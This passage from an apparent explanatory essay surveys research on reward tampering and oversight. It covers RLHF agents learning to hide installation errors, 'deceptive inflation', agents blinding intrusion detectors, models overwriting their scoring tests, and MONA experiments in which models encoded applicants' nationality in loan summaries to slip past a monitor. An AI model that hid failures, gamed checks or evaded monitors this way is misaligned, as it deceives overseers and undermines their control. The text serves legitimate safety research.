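Most of the improvement came from switching to immediate approval. Agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered when they came across the blocks on the way to apples, but they didn't go looking for them. Decoupling reduced tampering further, from 18% to 6% with a policy gradient method. The agent that received the true reward directly also tampered 6% of the time. It had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its tampering was presumably accidental.

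The detector had an effect similar to that of the person who catches the robot putting books in the box. It was a neural network that penalized suspected tampering and ended the episode when it was confident enough. It caught every case of tampering by an existing agent. But the penalty led an agent trained against the detector to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes the agent tampered without triggering the detector.

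Decoupled approval did well here without trying to recognize tampering. But the approval came from a neural network that had already learned the value of each action from the true reward. A human evaluator would need comparable foresight. She also couldn't rely on seeing the results to correct her mistakes, because the agent may never carry out the action she scores.

### The dispute over rewards from the environment

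In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) want to reduce reliance on people's foresight. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert approves a health assistant's advice or a proposed experiment without seeing the consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover strategies whose value the expert fails to appreciate. They favour *grounded rewards*, which are signals from the environment such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

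In Silver and Sutton's distinction, people as well as sensors can provide grounded rewards. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty provides one because she is reporting a consequence of the assistant's recipe, whereas an expert who judges the recipe on paper does not. On this point, Silver and Sutton are arguing for hindsight. But a grounded reward can still be wrong. The scale under the toy box measures a real consequence of the robot's actions, and it can't distinguish three books from three toys.

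Silver and Sutton suggest two levels of learning so that users can choose the goal. At the lower level, the agent maximizes a reward that a neural network computes from measurements of the environment. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. At the upper level, the user's feedback adjusts how the network selects and combines the measurements. They argue that this lets people correct a bad reward function gradually, for instance when an agent that maximizes paperclip production begins to cause concern. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another, and concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

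In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that agents will learn mainly from experience, but he thinks the plan to control them by letting user feedback choose which combination of measurements to reward will fail. He argues that a powerful agent could maximize fitness measurements by forcing the user to exercise forever. User feedback doesn't help if a powerful agent would behave dangerously under every available combination. Byrnes supports this premise with examples rather than a proof. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though nobody yet knows how to write it.

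The main disagreement is whether people will be able to correct the agent. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix bad rewards by trial and error today, and expects this to work for a while longer. He argues that it will fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, because the agent could then hide its intentions until people can no longer stop it. The gridworld agent that walks around the user to keep collecting rocks is a simple example of avoiding correction. The variant that ignores future changes to its settings shows that, at least in theory, an agent need not resist correction. But Silver and Sutton don't specify such a design, and their agents would learn continuously over long periods while their rewards changed, which is the situation Armstrong and colleagues warn about.

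User feedback at the upper level also has the weakness shown in the bedroom example. It can correct a grounded reward when the user sees the harm, but a user who sees only good measurements may be satisfied with a bad result. Byrnes also considers limiting the agent to short-term rewards, much as immediate approval does. He thinks this might reduce the danger but would sacrifice the long-term planning that makes the proposal attractive. He continued the argument in July 2026 with *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*.

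Developers already use automated tests of computer code as a grounded reward. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model on coding problems and found that it learned to overwrite the tests that scored it, although nobody had prompted it to cheat. Observing the training matters because a model that cheats after its release may have learned to do so even if training never rewarded cheating, as Byrnes points out in *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*. In this experiment, the automated score did reward it. A programmer who read the model's code could have seen the replaced tests and penalized the tampering.

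## An assistant that hides installation errors

People often judge a software agent only by a log or summary, while most of its work happens in the background. Lang and colleagues study what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation. Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. The log in this example is short enough that we can work out every quantity by hand.

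### What the evaluator sees

The assistant first installs the driver for an Nvidia graphics card, which always works and earns 1 point. It can then stop, or it can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability $p$. Success earns 10 more points, and failure subtracts 5.

The assistant can add `2>/dev/null` to the CUDA command, which discards error messages. A successful installation still prints a success message, but a failed one prints nothing. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than open ones, so the penalty for a hidden failure is $5 + r$ points, where $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding it.

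The evaluator compares attempts by reading their logs. If a log shows the driver installation and nothing after it, either the assistant stopped there or the CUDA installation failed and the assistant hid the errors. Let $h$ be her suspicion, the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees this log.

In general, Lang and colleagues describe an evaluator by her *belief* $B(\tau \mid o)$. For each observation $o$, here a log, it gives the probability she assigns to each trajectory $\tau$. She may arrive at these probabilities by careful reasoning or by a hunch, as long as they add up to 1. The return as it looks to her is the average of the true returns, weighted by her belief:

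$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid O(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

Here $O(\tau)$ is the log that trajectory $\tau$ produces. The two explanations of the driver-only log have true returns of $1$ and $-4 - r$, so she estimates its return as $(1-h) \cdot 1 + h(-4-r) = 1 - h(5+r)$.

| What happens after the driver installation | What the log adds | True return | Return as it looks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
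| The assistant stops | Nothing | $1$ | $1 - h(5+r)$ |
| CUDA installs, with or without errors hidden | Success message | $11$ | $11$ |
| CUDA fails openly | Error message | $-4$ | $-4$ |
| CUDA fails with errors hidden | Nothing | $-4-r$ | $1 - h(5+r)$ |

### What ordinary RLHF maximizes

The evaluator chooses between logs by the usual logistic rule, but she applies it to $G_{\text{obs}}$, the only returns she can estimate. The learning system assumes that she saw everything. Unlimited comparisons determine the returns behind her choices up to a constant, so the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and treats it as the true return. Training then maximizes

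$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\right]$$

when it should maximize $J(\pi)$, the policy's true expected return.

This derivation requires that a trajectory always produce the same log. If the log were partly random, the evaluator's choices between two trajectories would mix comparisons of different pairs of logs, and the usual formula would no longer recover $G_{\text{obs}}$ exactly. Lang and colleagues show that the problem also affects direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

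Suppose CUDA installs half the time ($p = 0.5$), hiding a failure subtracts 1 extra point ($r = 1$), and the evaluator thinks the two explanations of a driver-only log are equally likely ($h = 0.5$). The evaluator then values that log at $1 - 0.5 \times 6 = -2$.

| Policy after installing the driver | True value $J$ | Value as it looks $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
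| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. That policy succeeds half the time, for a return of 11. When it fails, the return is −5, but the log makes it look like −2. Policies that skip the driver have lower actual and apparent returns because CUDA can't install without it.

### When hiding errors stops paying

Hiding errors makes a difference only when CUDA fails. An open failure looks worth −4, and a hidden one looks worth $1 - h(5+r)$. Hiding therefore pays when

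$$1 - h(5+r) > -4, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad h < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

At a penalty of $r = 1$, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a driver-only log conceals a failure. This threshold falls to 50% at $r = 5$ and 20% at $r = 20$, and it doesn't depend on the chance of a successful installation. Because the evaluator never sees a hidden failure, a harsher penalty discourages hiding only to the extent that she suspects one, and it has no effect if $h = 0$.

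Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training a small reward model on a simulated evaluator's choices. They fixed $p$ at 0.5 and varied the suspicion and the penalty. The learned policy switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra, but the experiment didn't measure how suspicious real evaluators are.

A very suspicious evaluator doesn't always get the best policy either. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten, the penalty for hiding errors is still 1, and her suspicion is 0.9. The assistant should stop after the driver, for a return of 1, because trying CUDA has an expected return of −2.5 with errors logged and −3.4 with errors hidden. But stopping leaves the log she distrusts, so she values it at only −4.4. She values trying CUDA at −2.5 on average if errors are logged and about −2.9 if they are hidden. RLHF therefore trains the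 assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because logged errors show her that it hid nothing.

Whatever the level of suspicion, RLHF can't teach the assistant to stop as long as CUDA has some chance of installing. Hiding errors looks better than stopping by $p(10 + h(5+r))$ on average. When the installation fails, the log is the same as if the assistant had stopped, and when it succeeds, the log looks much better. Greater suspicion lowers the apparent value of stopping more than that of hiding, because stopping produces the suspicious log every time.

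### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define the evaluator's two possible errors about a trajectory as

$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau))$$

The *overestimation error* $E^+$ is the amount by which an attempt looks better than it was, and the *underestimation error* $E^-$ is the amount by which it looks worse. Averaging them over the trajectories that a policy $\pi$ produces gives $\bar{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\bar{E}^-(\pi)$. They use these averages to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

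- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ than the reference policy and also a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better, and people overestimate it more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ than the reference policy but also a lower $J$. People underestimate it less, but it gets worse results.

Hiding errors in the first example was deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimated the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average and did not overestimate the logging policy. Attempting the hopeless installation was overjustification, because it removed an underestimation of 5.4 points but lowered the true return by 3.5 points.

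Neither definition depends on the agent's intent. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive because it fits a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. By that standard, the robot hand that hovered in front of an object also deceived its evaluators. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. Fifteen minutes would cover last week's work, but the student describes it in detail for the full hour. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

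The second installation example can produce either failure. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, and a failed attempt loses 1. By default, a successful installation prints nothing, so it leaves the same log as not trying. The `--verbose` option makes the success visible, but it loses 1 point because it adds text to the log that the evaluator would rather not read.

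With a 50% chance of success, the default installation is the best choice, adding 2 points on average against 1.5 for the verbose one. But RLHF never teaches the assistant to choose it, because stopping after Python always looks better to the evaluator. A successful default installation leaves the same log as stopping, and a failed one leaves an error message. If the evaluator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success, RLHF teaches the assistant to stop and let her assume that NumPy is there. If she thinks the chance is less than 30%, RLHF teaches it to use the verbose option.

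### Why at least one of them must occur

At least one of these failures appears whenever RLHF, in the setting described here, selects the wrong policy. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest true value, and let $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ be one that RLHF selects because it has the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose $\pi^*$ does not maximize $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ does not maximize true value. By the theorem, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ then shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to $\pi^*$. The proof has four steps.

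1. For any trajectory, at most one of the two errors is above zero, and their difference is exactly the evaluator's mistake: $E^+(\tau) - E^-(\tau) = G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)$.

2. Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

3. Write this for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ and for $\pi^*$ and subtract:

$$\underbrace{J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)}_{\text{positive}} = \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J(\pi^*)}_{\text{negative}} + \left[\bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar{E}^+(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\bar{E}^-(\pi^*) - \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\right]$$

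4. The left side is positive because only $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has the highest apparent value. The first difference on the right is negative because only $\pi^*$ has the highest true value. The two brackets must therefore add up to more than zero, so at least one of them is positive. If overestimation rose, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ also looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If underestimation fell, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is also truly worse, which is overjustification.

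In the CUDA example with even odds, apparent value rises by 1, true value falls by 0.5, and overestimation rises by 1.5. Underestimation is zero for both policies.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the errors, and the selected policy may be better than it looks. Suppose action $a$ is worth 10, but the evaluator can't distinguish it from $b$, which is worth −100. Action $c$ is worth 5, and she can't distinguish it from $d$, which is worth 3. If she thinks each member of a pair is equally likely, $a$ looks worth −45 and $c$ looks worth 4. RLHF may then choose $c$, which she slightly underrates, and get only half the value of $a$. (The numbers are illustrative, but the case follows one in the appendix by Lang and colleagues.) So an evaluator can't conclude that training went well just because the results are better than she expected.

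The failures can also involve events outside the agent's control. In another of the paper's examples, chance decides whether an agent starts in a bad state, and the agent's route can make a bad start look the same to the human evaluator as a better one. RLHF can train the agent to give up real reward to hide a bad start or reveal a good one.

### Telling the learner what the evaluator believes

The learning system goes wrong partly because it treats the evaluator's judgement of a log as a judgement of what really happened. If it were also given her belief about what happened behind each log, it could look for a return function whose average under that belief explains each of her choices. When she rates a driver-only log, the system could then attribute the rating partly to stopping and partly to a hidden failure, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

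Several return functions may still explain the same choices. Take any function $G'$ that averages to zero under her belief for every possible log:

$$\sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, G'(\tau) = 0 \quad \text{for every } o$$

Adding $G'$ to the true return doesn't change any of her answers, so the learner can't tell from them whether to include it. The learner considers only functions that some assignment of rewards to states can produce, so no others matter. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions that leave her answers unchanged the *ambiguity*. It is more serious than the additive constant that remains under full observation, because it can change which policy is best.

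The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation prints the same message whether or not the assistant used `2>/dev/null`. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely, her choices show only that the two kinds of success are worth 10 on average. Each might be worth 10, or a success with errors logged might be worth 0 and one with errors hidden 20. Under the second assignment, with even odds and a penalty of 1, the expected return is 8 for hiding errors and −1.5 for logging them. A learner that happened to settle on this assignment would hide errors even though it modelled her belief perfectly.

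The NumPy example has no ambiguity, because other logs provide the missing information. If the assistant tries NumPy before Python and fails openly, comparing the result with doing nothing shows how much a failure lowers the value. Adding that amount to the value of an attempt that installs Python and then fails openly gives the value of Python alone. The silent log's apparent value is a weighted average of the values of Python alone and Python with NumPy. The weights are known, so the value of NumPy can be calculated.

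Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a belief-aware version in four settings, all with a penalty of 1.

| Setting | Ordinary RLHF learned to | Belief-aware RLHF learned to | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs 50% of the time, suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA installs 10% of the time, suspicion 0.9 | Try CUDA and log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy installs 50% of the time, trust in a silent log 0.9 | Stop | Install with default log | Install with default log |
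| NumPy installs 50% of the time, trust in a silent log 0.1 | Install with verbose log | Install with default log | Install with default log |

The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of the four settings, and ordinary RLHF found it in none. However, the theory guarantees success only in the two NumPy settings. Both CUDA settings have an ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the one success there to luck. The tests were also as favourable as possible, since the learner received the simulated evaluator's exact belief and her exact choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories.

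Correcting for beliefs does not always improve the policy either. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the evaluator's choices lead to policies even worse than the one that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. A learner would need another reason to choose a safe return function, or would have to act cautiously while several remained possible.

### How much the assumptions matter

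The correction depends on knowing the evaluator's belief, which developers can't observe directly and which differs between people. But Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed belief is small enough, the resulting error in the inferred returns is at most a fixed multiple of it. The multiple depends on how clearly the evaluator's judgements separate different return functions. If two return functions would lead to nearly the same choices, even a small error in the assumed belief could cause a large error in the inferred returns.

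The model also leaves out what the agent tells the evaluator. Her observations depend only on the computer's state, so the assistant can change the log by redirecting errors, but it can't write her a message claiming that CUDA is working. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. To interpret the owner's feedback, the learner would need to know how much the owner trusts such statements. Many assistants now report on their own work, so this omission probably makes the model too optimistic.

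The model is more pessimistic because it assumes that the evaluator doesn't know the policy. Suppose she knows that the assistant always tries CUDA and hides the errors. A driver-only log can then come only from a hidden failure, so with a penalty of 1 she correctly values it at −5. She then values the hiding policy at 3, its true value. If she knows that the assistant always stops, she values the same log at 1, which is also correct.

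Lang and colleagues prove that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ if the evaluator knows the policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly about probabilities. She can still misjudge a single attempt, but her probabilities match how often each explanation is true, so her overestimates and underestimates cancel. She could even work out the policy's expected return without reading the logs, and her feedback would still be correct on average.

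Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the policy also keeps changing during training. But it suggests that occasional audits could help. If an evaluator checks some driver-only logs and finds that most conceal failures, she should become more suspicious of the rest, perhaps enough that hiding errors no longer improves the policy's evaluations.

### Describing beliefs by features

A person reading a log is likely to think that the installation probably worked and that the assistant was a little careless. She doesn't assign probabilities to every sequence of states the computer might have passed through. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about features such as success and carelessness instead. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea mathematically.

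In their model, a trajectory $\tau$ has each feature $i$ to some true degree $\lambda_i(\tau)$. An evaluator who sees an observation $o$ believes that the feature is present to degree $\epsilon_i(o)$. If $R_i$ is how much she values the feature, then the true return and her score are

$$G(\tau) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\tau)\, R_i, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i$$

The values $R_i$ are the same in both formulas. With an accurate model of her beliefs, the learner can calculate the values from her scores and apply them to what really happened. When she praises the hovering robot hand, for example, the learner can infer that she values grasping and give reward only for real grasps.

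The method can work with very little data. In one example, a child scores four stories whose features the learner knows. The scores give the learner four equations, which are enough to work out that the child likes non-linear storytelling (2) and scary scenes (1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and broken rules (−2).

In another example, an evaluator scores a valid program at 4, unaware that it has a security vulnerability. If she has never noticed a vulnerability in any program, her scores contain no information about how much she minds them. A learner could then conclude that vulnerabilities are good without contradicting any of her scores.

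Suppose she also judges a program that is just as valid but has an obvious vulnerability, and scores it −6. (The scores are illustrative.) From the difference, the learner can infer that a vulnerability is worth −10 to her and revise the first program's score from 4 to −6, although she never realizes that she misjudged it. In general, Lang and Forré prove that her scores determine all the returns if the true features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of features she has believed she saw.

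This correction requires the learner to know that the first program has a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it. A developer who knew both could often just tell her. The approach is more useful if a system can estimate both on a large scale, even when nobody knows exactly which features the evaluator uses.

Lang and Forré therefore ask when an approximate model of her beliefs can replace the true one. The approximate model must be flexible enough to reproduce both her scores and the true returns, whatever she values. They say such a model *covers* the true one. If it also leaves no ambiguity, her scores again determine the true returns. These two requirements conflict, because a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the model it replaces.

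A simulated hand that must press a button on a two-by-two grid illustrates the conflict. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so mirror-image arrangements look the same to her. If the model allows any reward, pressing could earn 1 point in one arrangement and −1 in its mirror image, and the two would cancel in her scores. The ambiguity disappears if the designer knows that only pressing can earn reward and that the evaluator doesn't care about orientation. The designer must supply this knowledge because it can't be learned from the evaluator's feedback.

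For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose building the covering model from a large pretrained AI model. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to translate such a model's internal activity into concepts that people recognize. If a similar translation can reproduce both the true features and what the evaluator believes about them, the theory applies. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper contains no experiments. The approach also requires the pretrained model to represent what the evaluator missed, and extracting that information from the model is a separate problem.

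### When a better judge is not enough

These remedies try to interpret the evaluator's answers more accurately. In some cases, though, no answer she could give would lead to the right result, even if she knows exactly how much each outcome is worth. Lang and colleagues describe an agent with three actions. Actions $a$ and $b$ lead to outcomes that look different. Action $c$ is the best, and its outcome usually looks identical to that of $b$, but it occasionally produces the outcome of $a$. If the evaluator favours the appearance that $b$ and $c$ share, ordinary RLHF teaches the agent to choose $b$, which produces that appearance every time. If she favours the appearance of $a$, the agent chooses $a$.

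In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tried to separate a judge's skill from its access to information, using AI systems rather than people as judges. An AI agent repeatedly revised a piece of work, and simulated users that the agent couldn't reach measured whether each revision had helped. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse.

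The strongest judge without access to the simulated users read the full work, each change and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge accepted no harmful changes. This fits the theory, since the judge failed where it could not read the relevant evidence. Park and Choi describe their work as a preliminary draft and a pilot, and they leave tests on other models and tasks to later work.

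If the problem is that evaluators see too little, the direct remedy is to show them more. Showing them everything in every attempt would be expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few fully informed judgements with many based on partial views. In the CUDA example, an evaluator with access to the command history could see `2>/dev/null` and would not have to guess what an empty log meant.

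## A network defender judged before or after the results are known

An evaluator can also get more information by waiting for results. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 experiments with video clips, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer, debated how much the evaluator should rely on such results. In their example, an AI agent defends a network and earns a high reward when the evaluator concludes that no attack took place.

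### Why an evaluator would want to see the results

Suppose the agent proposes an odd combination of firewall settings. Networks with similar settings have had fewer break-ins, but nobody knows why. An evaluator who approves only what she understands will reject the proposal and lose the protection. Christiano finds it plausible that people depend heavily on regularities like this one, which they can observe but can't easily explain.

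Rejecting firewall settings she can't understand also puts her at a disadvantage. An agent trained on past results could learn that the settings work, so a rival who rewarded results would end up with the better defence. Christiano's broader plan was to use AI systems to strengthen evaluators, which he calls amplification, but he thought this might come too late. By the time she could understand the settings, the agent might be capable of subtler measures that she still couldn't follow.

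Dai asked why she couldn't look at the record. The agent wouldn't have to explain the settings if it could invite her to see for herself that they work.

### When "it worked" is the wrong conclusion

The record contains only the attacks the defender noticed. An agent rewarded when she concludes that nothing happened will search for actions that lead her to that conclusion, which include both protecting the network and disabling whatever would have alerted her. Christiano answered Dai that once the defender accepts a successful result as proof that the action was good, the agent may again know something she doesn't, such as why an action that looked good was bad.

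Suppose attackers try to break in ten times a month. The firewall settings stop eight attempts, and her detector reports the other two. A change to the logging software stops none, but it keeps all ten out of the detector's reports. If she judges by results, she will rate the logging change higher, and another month of waiting will only confirm her opinion. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Dai doubted that this danger had much to do with AI. He first asked whether an evaluator who treated each proposal as her own idea would be any worse off than if she made all the decisions herself. Christiano replied that someone who makes sophisticated decisions herself understands why they work, unless she hits on a misleading action by bad luck or runs a very powerful search over possible actions. He considers such a search dangerous for the same reason the agent is.

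Dai then imagined a person defending her own network with an imperfect detector. She tries many things, and one of them happens to make the detector miss attacks. She concludes that this action works and does more of it. Christiano had said that people need to reason from past success, so Dai pointed out that they don't always understand why their own decisions work.

Dai seems right that the person and the agent's evaluator make the same mistake. But Christiano's exception for powerful searches suggests that the mistake would happen much more often in training. Suppose one in 10,000 possible changes blinds the detector. A person who tries 20 changes has about a 0.2% chance of trying one of these. A training process that tries 100,000 will almost certainly find one, then reinforce it because nothing else scores better.

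### Informed oversight

Christiano calls the underlying problem *informed oversight*, which means making sure the evaluator knows whatever the agent knows about its action. If the agent has learned that the logging change blinds the detector, she needs to know that too. Watching all the network's traffic wouldn't be enough, because a sequence of bits can look harmless and still cause a lot of trouble.

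Christiano also gives the example of an agent that has to paint original pictures. The evaluator can't tell from a painting alone whether the agent copied it. If the agent looked up other artists' work in an external memory, she can check what it looked at, but she would need new techniques to find out whether its neural network had memorized the work during training.

She wouldn't have to understand everything the agent computes. Christiano compares this to linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than designing the model by hand, yet the fitted model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

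Dai suggested that the agent explain each action, and that the evaluator give low approval to anything she doesn't understand. He also suggested giving her the agent's training data. Christiano answered that every action has many consequences she understands and many she doesn't, so it isn't clear what it would mean to approve only the actions she understands. The training data might help, but she may not be able to learn as much from it as the agent did. Limited resources also restrict how many actions she can judge. If judging an action takes ten times the resources of choosing it, she can judge fewer than one action in ten.

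Even complete access to the agent's knowledge might not be enough. Training could favour an agent with some unrelated line of thought merely because that thought triggers a flaw in her evaluation. The agent wouldn't know about the flaw, so she couldn't discover it by reading the agent's knowledge.

### Results that come too late

Many results also arrive too late to train on. An agent's work in basic science might improve cancer treatment decades from now, but nobody can train an agent by trial and error when each attempt takes 40 years. Christiano sees no real alternative to a reward that includes the evaluator's predictions about the distant future. With such a reward, the agent's long-term judgement can be only as good as the evaluator's.

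She can still use early results to improve her predictions. For example, the agent could apply the firewall settings, and she could study a week of traffic before estimating the settings' effect over a year. But the agent could tamper with that week of traffic too.

### Agents that follow approval

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano had already proposed an agent, Arthur, that acts on an evaluator's opinion of each action. Arthur estimates how highly the evaluator, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist.

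Arthur takes an action only when it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how well Arthur can do. The arrangement can still be useful because Hugh doesn't actually have to rate most actions. Arthur instead predicts how Hugh would rate them after hours of thought, perhaps with the help of computers, assistants or even hindsight. Hugh can also judge very small decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should examine, and many such decisions that he approves of may add up to better chess than he could play himself.

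Christiano expects errors in this design to be relatively mild. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too, and Hugh will soon notice unless he has approved of actions that hide the problem. By contrast, an agent pursuing a badly specified goal would have a reason to conceal the mistake.

Ratings can also cause problems when the human knows more than the agent. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh could instead base his rating on what Arthur knew at the time, or make the ratings reflect the stakes. If he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.9 for the detour and −100 for a collapse, driving across has an expected rating of −0.01, so Arthur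 takes the detour.

The essay on Arbital leaves some large questions open. Hugh might have to be extremely capable for Arthur to be as useful as an agent that pursues goals. Arthur might also need to pursue goals internally in order to predict Hugh's ratings. Hugh may also give high ratings to actions he doesn't understand, and an agent that searches for high ratings could find those actions. In the discussion with Dai, Christiano added that even an evaluator who never sees an action's results may approve of it because similar actions seemed to work before.

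### Ordinary training and MONA

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) developed a related idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because rewards from later steps don't affect how training adjusts the current action. The approval is non-myopic because the evaluator considers the action's long-term effects.

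At step $i$, in state $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action $a$ that maximizes the current reward plus all expected later rewards up to the last step, $T$:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

MONA replaces the sum with the evaluator's approval:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. She must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. In MONA, she evaluates the action the agent actually takes, unlike in the decoupled approval of Uesato and colleagues.

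Suppose the network defender works in two steps. First it either patches the servers or changes the logging, and the evaluator scores how useful this seems. She considers the logging change harmless but slightly less useful than patching. Later the defender earns a reward that depends on whether the network appears to have been safe. The scores are illustrative.

| First action | Approval now | Average reward later | Total under ordinary training | Score under MONA |
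|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch the servers | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Change the logging to hide attacks | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the logging change even though she scored it lower, because the later reward more than makes up the difference. MONA favours patching even if she doesn't realize that the logging change is sabotage, as long as she sees less benefit in it than in patching.

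Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a general version of this. An agent has an incentive to control something if a causal path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run from the current action through every later state to every later reward. In MONA, they stop at the immediate reward and the evaluator's approval. The agent therefore has no incentive to arrange high scores for later, but it still has one to make the evaluator think well of its current action.

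Removing an incentive doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model might tamper because of a disposition it acquired before this training, or it might come across an opportunity it did nothing to create.

### Easy tests and coded loan summaries

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. They gave both methods the same feedback, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier actions. Two of the environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

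In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on the share of the model's own tests that it passed. Because the model was already good at these problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

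Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that bad programs could easily pass. For example, a model could test a counting function only on an empty list and then write a program that always returns 0. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the reward it was optimizing, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

It is less clear why the model trained with MONA avoided trivial tests, which were also correct. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, about this in 2025. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to comprehensive tests, even without instructions to do so. If it had scored only correctness, MONA would have neither encouraged nor discouraged trivial tests. The researchers did not run that version.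 MONA may therefore depend on an evaluator who at least slightly dislikes the preparations for a trick.

The other language-model environment involved invented loan applications. The model summarized an application, and a monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its summary. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A decision earned 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, so the best average score without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

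MONA reached roughly this score. Models from ordinary training exceeded it and rarely triggered the monitor, because they had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. One summary was favourable to a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary emphasised how little money she had left. Changing the nationality greatly lowered the scores of models from ordinary training, but not of those trained with MONA.

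### The agent that can block the camera

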